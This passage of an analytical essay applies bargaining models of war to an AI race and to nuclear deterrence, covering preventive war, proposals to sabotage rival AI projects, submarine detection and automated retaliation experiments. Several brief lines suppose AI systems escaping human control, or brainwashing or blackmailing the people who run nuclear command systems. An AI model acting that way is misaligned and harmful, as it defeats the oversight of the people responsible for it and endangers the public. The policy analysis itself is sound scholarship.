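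The expense of holding off a rival indefinitely, which Slantchev also lists as a cause of war, can motivate a preventive war even when the rival is not gaining ground. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the burden of staying permanently ready to retaliate. In the letter, which Powell quotes, he feared that the cost would "either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship if it had to continue indefinitely. Eisenhower apparently believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union but worried about how long it could afford to do so.

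### When a rival may be arming in secret

In the simplest models of preventive war, power shifts because one economy grows faster than another, which nobody chooses. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts come instead from military investments, such as a nuclear weapons programme. A government can decide against such an investment if it expects to be attacked for making it. They show that when a rival can see the decision perfectly, peace prevails, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming. If the state can arm in secret, it may be tempted to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

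A variation on the two-period example shows why. Suppose A now receives 0.8 of the first prize. B can spend 0.2 on a secret programme that would reduce A's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.2 by the second period. A will get 0.6 of the second prize if B does not arm, but only 0.1 if B does. A can also attack now, before any weapon is ready.

| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the peace | A gets 1.4, B gets 0.6 | A gets 0.9, B gets 0.9 |
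| A attacks | A gets 1.3, B gets 0.5 | A gets 1.3, B gets 0.3 |

If A can see whether B is arming, A will attack if and only if B arms. B would get a payoff of 0.3 by arming and 0.6 by not arming, so it doesn't arm and there is no war.

If A cannot see whether B is arming, it has to guess. Let r be the probability A assigns to B arming. Peace is then worth 1.4 − 0.5r to A, which is less than the 1.3 it expects from attacking whenever r is above 0.2. A will therefore attack even when it thinks B is probably not arming. B cannot solve this by never arming, because if A came to rely on that, B would gain by arming. In the only stable outcome, both sides act unpredictably. B arms 20% of the time and A attacks 60% of the time, so four out of five attacks hit a rival that was not arming.

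Partial evidence that lowers A's estimate of the chance that B is building the weapon from 30% to 10% prevents a war, but a false alarm that raises it from 10% to 30% starts one. Private information plays a different role here than in theories of mutual optimism, because A and B agree about today's balance of power and about what the weapon would do. A is unsure only about whether B is building it.

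Debs and Monteiro use the argument to discuss the causes of the Iraq War. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, saying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but found no stockpiles. The case fits the pattern of attacking a rival that was not arming, though scholars still dispute how much the suspected weapons mattered to the decision.

Even a large shift in power need not lead to war if the declining state can learn what the rising one wants. But a hostile rising state has a strong incentive to look friendly until it is strong enough to act. *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, presents a model in which the declining state adopts limited containment, short of war. This makes feigning cooperation less worthwhile for a hostile state, so a rising state that cooperates anyway gives believable evidence of good intentions. In the model,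 preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that the two sides' goals conflict, and a state that is still unsure does better to compete than to attack.

### A race for advanced AI

Many strategists expect the race for advanced AI to produce a large, fast shift in power. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people, and with superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all of them. If one country's AI began to improve itself, a lead of a few months might grow into an overwhelming advantage.

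Pruet and colleagues consider a simple case with two countries. One leads in AI and can either race ahead or accept an agreement that preserves rough parity. The other is permanently behind and can either try to cripple the leader's AI or wait. If AI improves gradually as countries invest more in it, the country behind would lose by attacking and can tolerate the results of waiting. If a small lead suddenly brings a decisive advantage, waiting may leave it worse off than attacking would. In the two-period example, the gradual case corresponds to a chance of winning that will fall to 0.5, and the sudden case to one that will fall to 0.2.

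Pruet and colleagues also describe a case between these two, "spiky" AI, in which systems become extraordinarily good in a few areas, such as cybersecurity. The effect on power depends on which areas. A country might see a dangerous shift coming in one kind of warfare while its position in the others barely changes.

The danger depends on what governments expect as well as on what AI does. Pruet and colleagues note that a country is less likely to take drastic action if it believes it has time to respond to a rival's advance. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a policy exercise, participants discussed what the United States should do if China crossed the threshold to AGI first. How seriously they took options that could help American AI but destabilise relations with China depended on how valuable they thought it was to get there first. They also wanted the government to be able to find out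 quickly whether the advantage of being first would last. The exercise shows how people reason about a scenario, but real leaders may behave differently.

Powell's condition suggests one reason to doubt that the race would end in open war between nuclear powers. If a war would destroy more than half of what is at stake, the threshold rises above 1, and the chance of winning cannot change by that much. Suppose two evenly matched countries could fight a war that destroyed 80% of the value. Fighting now would be worth 0.1 of the total to each. A country that waited until it was certain to lose could still settle by giving its rival as little as 0.2, which is all the rival would gain by winning, and keep up to 0.8.

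But this assumes that a later war would be as destructive as one today. If superintelligence allowed its owner to win with almost no losses, the country behind could expect to keep almost nothing, and even a war today worth 0.1 might look better. The argument for preventive war over AI therefore depends on AI making victory less destructive for the winner as well as more likely, which between nuclear powers means overcoming the other side's ability to retaliate. This also helps explain why writers on the subject mostly discuss sabotage, which does the attacker much less harm than war if it does not escalate.

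### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 report by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, contains the best-known proposal for managing this danger. They argue that great powers will disable a rival's AI project before it gives that rival sole control of superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. The methods range from covert operations that degrade training runs, the computing jobs that produce new models, to physical attacks on data centres. Each country holds back because it expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain sole control. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Their proposal also includes limits on the spread of dangerous AI capabilities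 and continued competition in AI.

In Debs and Monteiro's terms, this is the case in which a state can see whether its rival is arming and threatens to attack if it is. Such a threat keeps the peace only if each country can recognise a dangerous project in time to stop it and can tell it apart from ordinary commercial development. Otherwise a country may miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. In August 2025, AI Frontiers published an article on its *Peace & Security* pages arguing that reliable observation is harder than the proposal's supporters acknowledge, and it published a reply to critics the following month.

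Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the proposal into three claims and estimates the likelihood of each, assuming the United States leads and China is behind. He counts the sabotage as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months.

- **China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).** China has strong intelligence services, and American AI companies probably can't keep it from following their work. Progress will probably also be slow enough for China to notice. But many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, and spying on a project does not reveal what its results will do to the balance of power.
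- **If so, China will carry out the sabotage (about 60%).** It has no other way to make sure that an all-powerful United States would respect its sovereignty. But it may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models.
- **If it does, the United States will back down (about 60%).** The American public cares more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world, and China may offer to restrain its own AI in return. But American leaders may think China is bluffing, refuse to look weak, or move their AI work to protected sites.

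Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%. This is the right way to combine them because each assumes that the earlier claims hold, but the result is only as reliable as Delaney's judgment on each. In the remaining 75% of cases, China might not see the danger, might decide against sabotage, or might attack a United States that refused to give way. These outcomes carry very different risks of war.

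Delaney's second claim involves the commitment problem. The United States could promise not to overthrow the Chinese government, but once it had a decisive advantage, international pressure could no longer make it keep that promise. Delaney suggests building the promise into the AI itself. The rules for an American model could forbid it to help overthrow foreign governments and require it to block attempts to build another model without this safeguard. He doubts that the US government would want to restrict itself that much. China would also need a way to check that the model contained these rules and would follow them.

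### Doubts about the threat

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined the sabotage proposal soon after it appeared. Mazarr summarises their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Neither is likely to have intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A country might also reach superintelligence before its rival struck and use it to prevent the strike. Worst of all, each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and might attack over a misunderstanding.

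Delaney reports answers to several of these points. The computing power for advanced AI is concentrated in relatively few places and fairly easy to sabotage. An attacker could start with cyberattacks and cable cutting long before it considered missiles, and each step would show its rival which developments it would not tolerate. A vague threshold can also deter. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its drones, but it would probably send more if it were sure none would be shot down.

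Part of this disagreement comes from different standards of success. An attacker might need to hit hundreds of targets to destroy a country's AI industry, but far fewer to delay it by six months. A short delay only postpones the shift in power, though, and the attacker may have to strike repeatedly against a rival that has learned to protect itself. Vague thresholds are also better at deterring the leader than at reassuring it. If American leaders can't tell what would provoke China, they may slow down, but they may also conclude that an attack could come at any time.

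Mazarr's deeper objection is that the Cold War comparison is backwards. Mutual assured destruction depended on both sides having a second-strike capability, but the sabotage proposal requires AI projects to remain vulnerable to a first strike. Delaney notes that those who want the threat of sabotage to work should therefore put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, because it would hide projects from foreign spies, whereas those who prefer an American lead should protect data centres and spread training across several sites. A country that took the second course for ordinary commercial or military reasons could therefore appear to its rival to be preparing to break out.

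Mazarr also disputes that the shift will be sudden. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between some discoveries and their practical use. That would leave no single moment when one country had a chance to dominate all the others. He adds that leaders' beliefs matter as much as the facts, and that in early 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to expect a sudden strategic defeat. Powell's condition supports the idea that gradual shifts are less dangerous, since a declining state can be compensated for many small shifts, but it does not show that the shifts will be gradual.

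### Other ways to avert an attack

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of expert papers, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller sorts the ways to dissuade a rival from attacking into three groups. The first two are the familiar ones, punishment and denial. Denial here means protecting, hiding or duplicating AI facilities. The third is making peace more attractive to the rival, for example by sharing technology or being open about AI work.

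Denial and punishment both face difficulties that are specific to AI. A country can't easily punish a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination if it can't prove who was responsible. Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it doesn't reduce the fear that motivates the attack, and secrecy may increase that fear. Only Mueller's third approach, sharing the technology, reduces what the rival expects to lose by waiting. It addresses the commitment problem directly, because technology that a rival already has is harder to take back than a promise to share it later. But a government may be unwilling to give up part of its lead by sharing. Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a country may attack to stop a decisive weapon that its rival could never have built.

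In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps questions whether slower progress would be safer. She fears a long period in which neither side knows how close the other is to AGI, and suggests that a faster and more open race could reduce the danger of miscalculation. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage sees speed itself as a threat, because competitors under pressure neglect safety and security. Kreps's view is partly compatible with Mazarr's, because a gradual shift is easier to bargain over, but only if both sides can follow it. A slow, secret race would resemble the hidden arming that Debs and Monteiro describe.

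Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply the idea of denial more broadly. They advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down, and it draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. If it worked, the United States would have less to fear from a Chinese breakthrough and so less reason to attack first. In the two-period example, this is like raising the declining state's future chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.5. But a rival could see these preparations as an attempt to gain an advantage, particularly if it could not match them.

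Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds political commitments to this kind of protection. Washington and Beijing would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind and gather better intelligence on foreign AI. Mazarr concedes that the two countries do not trust each other enough for promises alone to solve the problem. The plan includes the investment and protection so that neither country has to rely on those promises.

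Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to study why restraint is so difficult. He begins with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain if neither did. The United States and China would see the most economic growth if they cooperated, but in Root's version each is better off sabotaging the other, so both do. He then adds "wonder weapons" produced by AGI, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, all of which make the rivalry less stable. In many other games, repeated play instead gives players a reason to cooperate, because they expect to meet again.

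The outcome of a game like this depends heavily on the payoffs its author chooses. Root's last model adds dangers that grow for both countries as AI advances, such as misuse by others or systems that escape human control. These dangers can make it worthwhile for the countries to cooperate on preventing the spread of dangerous AI. RAND describes a similar choice in its summary of another study. Each country may race because slowing down could give the other a decisive edge, or both may decide that the risks of racing outweigh the benefits of arriving first. Even then, each would need evidence that the other was holding back. Delaney expects that without reliable ways to check that a rival is keeping an agreement, both sides would be under pressure to break it first.

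## The view that nuclear weapons limit the harm of misjudging power

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to let any country conquer a rival that has nuclear weapons. He means the argument to hold even for superintelligence. He therefore doubts an assumption behind plans to sabotage or protect AI projects, that the country with the best AI might soon be able to defeat everyone else. If he is right, a government could badly misjudge a rival's army, or its AI, and still have an overwhelming reason not to invade.

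### An auction in risk

Before 1945, a state usually had to defeat a rival's army before it could threaten to destroy the rival's cities. A state with nuclear missiles can destroy cities without winning a battle first, and Fearon follows Schelling in seeing this as the main thing nuclear weapons changed. Such a state no longer has to match an attacker's armies to be safe.

Fearon's example is North Korea, whose population is less than half of South Korea's, 7% of the United States' and 2% of China's. In an earlier age, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today its nuclear forces make it fairly safe from invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make it give up its weapons programme. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not give a country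 much military advantage over a rival like North Korea. The example does not isolate the effect of nuclear weapons, because Seoul is so close to the border that North Korea could also devastate it with conventional missiles.

Fearon compares wars between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the bigger, stronger or more skilful side tends to win. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the outcome depends at least as much on how much each side cares about the dispute as on military strength.

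A short calculation shows why. Suppose A and B dispute a territory that is worth 1 to A, and a nuclear war would cost each of them 50. If A stands firm, it suffers a nuclear war with probability r and otherwise gets the territory. This is better than giving way, which is worth 0, only if

(1 − r) × 1 > r × 50,

so A will accept a risk of up to 1/51, or about 2%. If the territory is worth 5 to B, B will accept a risk of up to 5/55, or about 9%. B can raise the risk to 3% and expect A to back down, even if A has much the stronger army.

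In such a contest, A needs to know how much B cares about the dispute, but not exactly how good B's tanks are. If A wrongly expects B to back down once the risk of nuclear war reaches 1%, it may help push the risk higher than either side intended. Repeated crises are dangerous even when both sides judge each other correctly. Ten crises that each carry a 2% risk create about an 18% chance of at least one nuclear war. Fearon accepts that such a war remains possible, and thinks it is most likely where both sides care intensely, as they did over Berlin and Cuba and may over Kashmir or Taiwan.

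### When no disagreement about winning rules out a deal

The bargaining model gives the same result for a full-scale war. A deal is impossible only if A's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by more than the combined costs of war, measured as a share of the prize. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so if the combined costs exceed the value of the prize, there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war, even if each is certain of victory.

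A war between nuclear powers might stay conventional, so each government must weight the cost of nuclear war by its probability. Suppose conventional fighting would cost each side 0.05, nuclear war would cost each a further 50, and both put the chance of the war turning nuclear at 1%. Each side's expected cost is then 0.05 + 0.01 × 50 = 0.55, and the combined cost is 1.1. At these costs, a 1% risk is enough for a deal to exist however much the two sides disagree about who would win.

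But governments also have to estimate the damage they would suffer in a war. Suppose both governments give A an 80% chance of winning a conventional war, and A's generals also believe they could destroy B's nuclear forces at the start. A then expects damage of only 0.05 and values war at 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. B is sure its submarines would survive and expects A to suffer damage of 0.55, so it thinks war is worth only 0.25 to A. B offers A a share of 0.3, believing this to be more than enough, and A attacks. B would have conceded much more if it had known what A believed. The governments went to war because they disagreed about whether B could retaliate, even though they agreed about the conventional balance.

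Nuclear weapons therefore protect against misjudgment only if both sides believe the weapons would survive an attack and reach their targets. For this reason, Fearon holds that AI could undo the effects of nuclear weapons only by making a disarming first strike possible or by providing a nearly perfect defence.

### The chance of destroying every launcher

A disarming first strike has to destroy almost all of the other side's nuclear launchers at once. Suppose B has 100 hidden launchers and A has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five survive, and the chance that A destroys all 100 is about 0.6% (0.95 to the power of 100). If A can raise its chance against each launcher to 99%, its chance of destroying all of them rises to about 37%.

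This result depends heavily on A's chances against each launcher being independent. Suppose A's attack relies on one AI tracking system. The system works nine times in ten, and A then destroys each launcher with probability 0.999. B deceives the system one time in ten, and A then destroys only about half of the launchers. A's average chance against each launcher is still about 95%, but it now destroys all 100 about 81% of the time.

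| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, independent | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99%, independent | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9%, independent | 0.1 | 90% |
| 95% on average, with one shared tracking system | 5 | 81% |

So a calculation that treats each launcher separately can make a nuclear force look much safer than it is. Shared causes of failure also make a failed attack worse for the attacker, who in this example would face about 50 surviving launchers one time in ten. A defender can guard against a single point of failure by relying on several kinds of weapon. If A needs separate methods to find submarines, trucks and bombers, and each method has an independent 90% chance of working, all three will work only 73% of the time.

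How sure A must be that a first strike will succeed depends on what it expects to happen if it does not strike. If A values success at 1 and any retaliation at −50, it must be more than 98% sure of destroying all of B's launchers. If B has 100 launchers and the chances of destroying each are independent, A needs about a 99.98% chance against each one. But if A believes that B is about to attack, even a 95% chance against each may look attractive, because A would face an average of five launchers instead of 100. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely, partly because it requires near certainty. He is more concerned about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other will fire first.

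Fearon also argues that A could not know these probabilities. A first strike consists of thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse them all together. AI could improve simulations of the strike, but they would still rest on assumptions untested in a real war. An attacker can measure a missile's accuracy on a test range but has no comparable way to measure how many of its systems would fail together during a real strike.

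### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines and missiles on trucks survive mainly by staying hidden. Pruet and colleagues considered what would happen to the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class submarines if undersea sensing advanced ten times faster. If the acceleration came by 2030, then before the last submarine first went to sea, the science of detection would already be fifty years beyond the level once expected for the end of that submarine's service. They meant this as an illustration of how unprepared military planners are for such speed, not a prediction. Faster research could also make submarines quieter, so it would not necessarily make them easy to find.

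Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that AI will make it much easier to locate submarines, missiles and warheads. They add that even the impression that a rival can do this might undermine deterrence. Each nuclear power would then have to take less clear signs of an attack seriously and keep its forces closer to immediate launch. They also fear that swarms of autonomous weapons could quickly knock out command posts or the nuclear weapons themselves.

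In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) gives the most detailed argument that AI could make a disarming strike possible. He expects the danger by the mid-2030s if one country has a large lead in AI. In some conditions, radar satellites can detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites with suitable lasers could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Satellites would detect a submarine only from time to time, so underwater drones would have to follow it. The same radar satellites could also look for missile trucks.

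Pimpale thinks these drones are held back mainly by the difficulty of operating without human control, which AI could solve. The political scientist Michael Horowitz puts more weight on hardware and physics. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he points out that such drones are small, have little power and can hardly communicate under water. Watching even the narrow passages that some countries' submarines must use would take so many sensors that a navy would need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

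An attacker that has located a truck-mounted launcher still has to pass on its position and fire a weapon, and the launcher may have moved by the time the weapon arrives. Pimpale notes that a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. In that time, a truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than eight kilometres. The attacker would have to track every launcher in a large country at once, or use weapons that can change course in flight.

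Defenders can also mislead the sensors. Suppose B adds 100 decoys that A cannot tell from B's 100 real launchers, and A has 150 weapons to fire at them. A will leave 50 targets alone, and on average 25 of these will be real launchers. Fearon draws on *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, in which the RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that a defender can make the attacker's task as hard as it likes by adding decoys and other deceptions, probably with the help of AI. According to Fearon, Geist also argues from theoretical computer science that combining the readings of many sensors into one picture of where everything is may be too complex for any computer, even a quantum one.

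This last argument may prove less than it seems to, because a problem that no computer can solve exactly in every case may still have good approximate solutions in many practical cases. The argument about decoys is stronger, because it requires only that the defender can make decoys faster than the attacker can learn to recognise them.

Fearon adds that not even a superintelligence can predict a random choice. If a commander decides where to send a launcher by tossing a coin in private, nobody can know its destination in advance, though a satellite may still see where it goes. Fearon also passes on a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where hunters can't follow.

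### Missile defence and what it costs

An attacker would not need to destroy all of its rival's missiles in a first strike if it could shoot down those that survived. Fearon thinks missile defence is even harder than a disarming strike, because it has to stop nearly every warhead, while the rival can choose how to send them. Some missiles can change course unpredictably in flight, and decoys are cheaper than warheads. Concern about American missile defences seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would avoid them. If missiles could no longer get through, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance, perhaps along drug trafficking routes. Fearon seems to doubt that AI would detect every such attempt.

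Pimpale thinks that a country behind in AI could restore its deterrent only for a while by building more weapons, because AI could make interceptors cheaper than missiles for the leading country. During the Cold War, an interceptor cost far more than a missile, so an attacker could always overwhelm a defence by building more missiles. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 in the leading country only, that country could afford tens of thousands of them in orbit, and its rival would spend more on each new missile than the leader spent on stopping it.

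Pimpale's own evidence supports a smaller saving. At the two rocket launch companies whose accounts he examines, research and development makes up 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales another 21% or 22%. If AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to cut the cost of manufacturing and launching by roughly two thirds to four fifths. Pimpale does argue that parts are overpriced for similar reasons. For example, a device that satellites use for orientation can sell for over $100,000, although its physical components may cost a few thousand. But his illustration uses a drop from $10 million to $100,000, a factor of 100.

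Fearon would also expect delays. Even with a brilliant interceptor design, a government must build factories, train crews and settle many disputes between officials before it has a working defence, which gives the rival time to respond. Still, Pimpale identifies a real weakness in arguments that list what a defender could do. A poor country may know exactly how to restore its deterrent but be unable to pay for it. The cheapest responses may also be the most dangerous. Nuclear devices hidden in a foreign city would deter, but an accident or their discovery could start the war they were meant to prevent.

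### Attacks on command systems

An attacker might not need to destroy a defender's nuclear weapons if it could stop the order to use them. Fearon replies that states can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks and protect the necessary radio messages with encryption and printed tables of random codes. He adds that disabling communications would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, also argue that nuclear weapons rely on fairly simple technology, much of it familiar to engineers of the 1950s, which leaves less for a hacker to attack.

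Isolating a nuclear command system from other networks does not guarantee its safety. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, point to Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer attack that reached offline systems at an Iranian nuclear facility. They also report war games in which many players who could exploit a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system chose to do so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. Access to an enemy's systems may therefore tempt a government to strike even if the advantage would be temporary.

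Pimpale doubts that an attacker could take over a rival's warning system, but thinks AI could find enough weaknesses to confuse or delay it. Confusion or delay may be the more realistic danger. Fearon says he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system, though he thinks nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser problems.

### How confidence affects what states do with AI

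Horowitz does not think the evidence can settle these disputes yet, since armed forces have barely begun to use modern AI in nuclear operations. He argues that a state confident it could retaliate after any attack has little reason to speed up its decisions or hand them to machines, while a state that fears its nuclear forces would not survive one may accept an unreliable system in order to respond faster. He expects vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation than the United States. He thinks Russia's interest in nuclear-armed drones may come from a sense that its conventional forces are weak.

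A country that gets better at tracking its rival's submarines may make itself less safe, because the rival may respond by putting its missiles under faster and less careful control. Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest when a technology is new, because users tend to trust it too much then. A navy that overrates its tracking system might take risks in a crisis that it would otherwise avoid.

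Horowitz adds that the danger to hidden forces will grow if AI and related technologies advance faster than most experts assumed. To show how uncertain forecasts are, he cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected AI to take about 45 years to do mathematical research. That forecast was much too slow, since AI was solving famous open problems within a decade. Batteries and underwater communications have not necessarily advanced as quickly.

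Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that AI has any single effect on deterrence. AI can help governments estimate a rival's capabilities and intentions, and it can make threats more frightening by speeding up retaliation. But a threat also has to include a promise that the rival will be safe if it complies. That promise is harder to believe if machines act too fast for anyone to stop them, or if the rival can't tell whether anyone could. Lonergan also cites Geist's suggestion that AI may work as a "fog of war machine" because it is so useful for deception.

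### Deterrence through uncertainty

Uncertainty can protect nuclear forces because an attacker who is unsure of success has reason to wait. Fearon similarly argues that if hackers may have broken into a country's weapons, its generals can't be sure that a complicated operation will work, and they won't know whether a malfunction was caused by their own side or the enemy. He thinks this could slightly favor peace if it affects both sides about equally. A country that could find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling its rival's systems would gain a large advantage, at least for a while.

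Schelling used uncertainty differently, to explain how a state can credibly threaten nuclear war. If B can retaliate, A would be mad to start a nuclear war deliberately, so B has little reason to believe a threat to start one. But A can raise the risk that war breaks out by accident or through loss of control. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". He compared it to two mountain climbers tied together. One of them can't credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but he can make a fall more likely by moving closer to the edge, and so frighten the other into giving way. The auction that Fearon describes works through threats of this kind.

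Whether uncertainty makes a crisis safer depends on what governments are uncertain about. A government that doubts its attack would succeed is more cautious, but one that doubts its own missiles would survive an attack has a reason to fire them early. AI is likely to improve both tools for deception, which create the first kind of doubt, and tools for tracking missiles, which create the second.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

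Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation could make a nuclear threat more believable. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing his steering wheel out of the window, because the other driver then knows that only he can prevent a crash. Similarly, if a leader hands the launch decision to a computer, his opponent can no longer expect him to lose his nerve.

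During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partial precedent for automated retaliation, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. The system was meant to guarantee retaliation, but a person still made the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a fully automated system could help an aggressor.

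In their first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the British public read two versions of a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. In the first, President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. After answering questions about it, participants read the second, in which he threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. Half read that Putin would make the final decision, and the other half read that an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

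After the vague warning, 35% of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored it. An explicit nuclear threat raised that share to 56% and lowered support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia from 54% to 45%. The effect was larger when a computer, rather than Putin, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Respondents then put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher and the risk of an accidental launch 13 points higher, and 20% strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11%.

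The description of the automated system stressed that a computer would make the final decision, which may have exaggerated the difference. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that line for a second experiment with about 1,060 people. People still found the automated threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to defy it.

In October 2024 they repeated the harder version with 117 members of the British Parliament, each of whom read all three kinds of threat. The politicians were much less impressed than the public. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at 34% after the vague warning, 38.5% after an explicit threat under Putin's control and 39% after an automated one. The last two figures are too close to count as different, but the politicians were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz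 and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have found backing down easier to justify to voters.

In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) say that automation made threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. The combined evidence from the three experiments is weaker than this suggests. The public found automated threats more credible but the politicians did not, and the effect on backing down was clear only in the first and third experiments. People answering a survey also face none of the pressures of a real crisis.

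The experiments leave out the difficulty of verifying a state's commitment, which matters for judging power. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated case, that the system was on. A real government might have no such proof. In a game of chicken, a driver can see the other's steering wheel fly out of the window, but a state that wanted to look committed could pretend to have switched the system on, or keep a secret way of turning it off.

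Goldstein and Salib fear that governments could adopt automated retaliation if they believed AI was about to make their arsenals useless. Such a system might launch nuclear weapons unless someone sent it a coded message at regular intervals. This could restore deterrence, but a missed message might start a nuclear war. For now, China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have promised to keep AI out of key decisions about using nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let machines make the decision, and that arms races, miscalculation and the speed of AI are greater dangers.

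### Small wars under a nuclear stalemate

If nuclear weapons make a great war very unlikely, they may make smaller wars more tempting. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox and usually credit it to Glenn Snyder, who wrote in 1961 that a more stable nuclear balance makes the balance at lower levels of violence less stable. In 1999, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir, hoping its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the result. India fought back, and scholars who doubt that nuclear threats can win territory count this as a case where such a threat failed.

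Judgments about conventional strength still matter in such conflicts, because the more certain two governments are that a war will stay small, the less nuclear weapons protect them from misjudging each other's armies. Suppose conventional fighting costs each side 0.05 and a nuclear war 50, as before, but both now think a limited war has only a one in a thousand chance of turning nuclear. Each side's expected cost falls from 0.55 to 0.1. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts A's chance at 0.4, no deal can satisfy both, just as if neither had nuclear weapons.

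Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, contrasts two explanations of the paradox. In what he calls the red-line model, both sides trust that mutual fear will keep a small war from growing, so they can fight one fairly safely. In the brinkmanship model, a small war always carries some risk of nuclear escalation, and a state may start one to use that risk against its rival. Johnson favours the second explanation and thinks AI will make fighting faster and harder to control. He supports this with two fictional accounts of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which show how escalation could happen but can't show how likely it is. He also acknowledges that most research on the paradox relies on only the US-Soviet and India-Pakistan rivalries.

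Better technology may not reduce the danger even if it works. Johnson quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis's comparison with the game of chicken, in which drivers with better brakes would just go faster, since they need the same amount of danger to frighten each other. If AI gave governments more reliable warning of an attack, they might take greater risks elsewhere.

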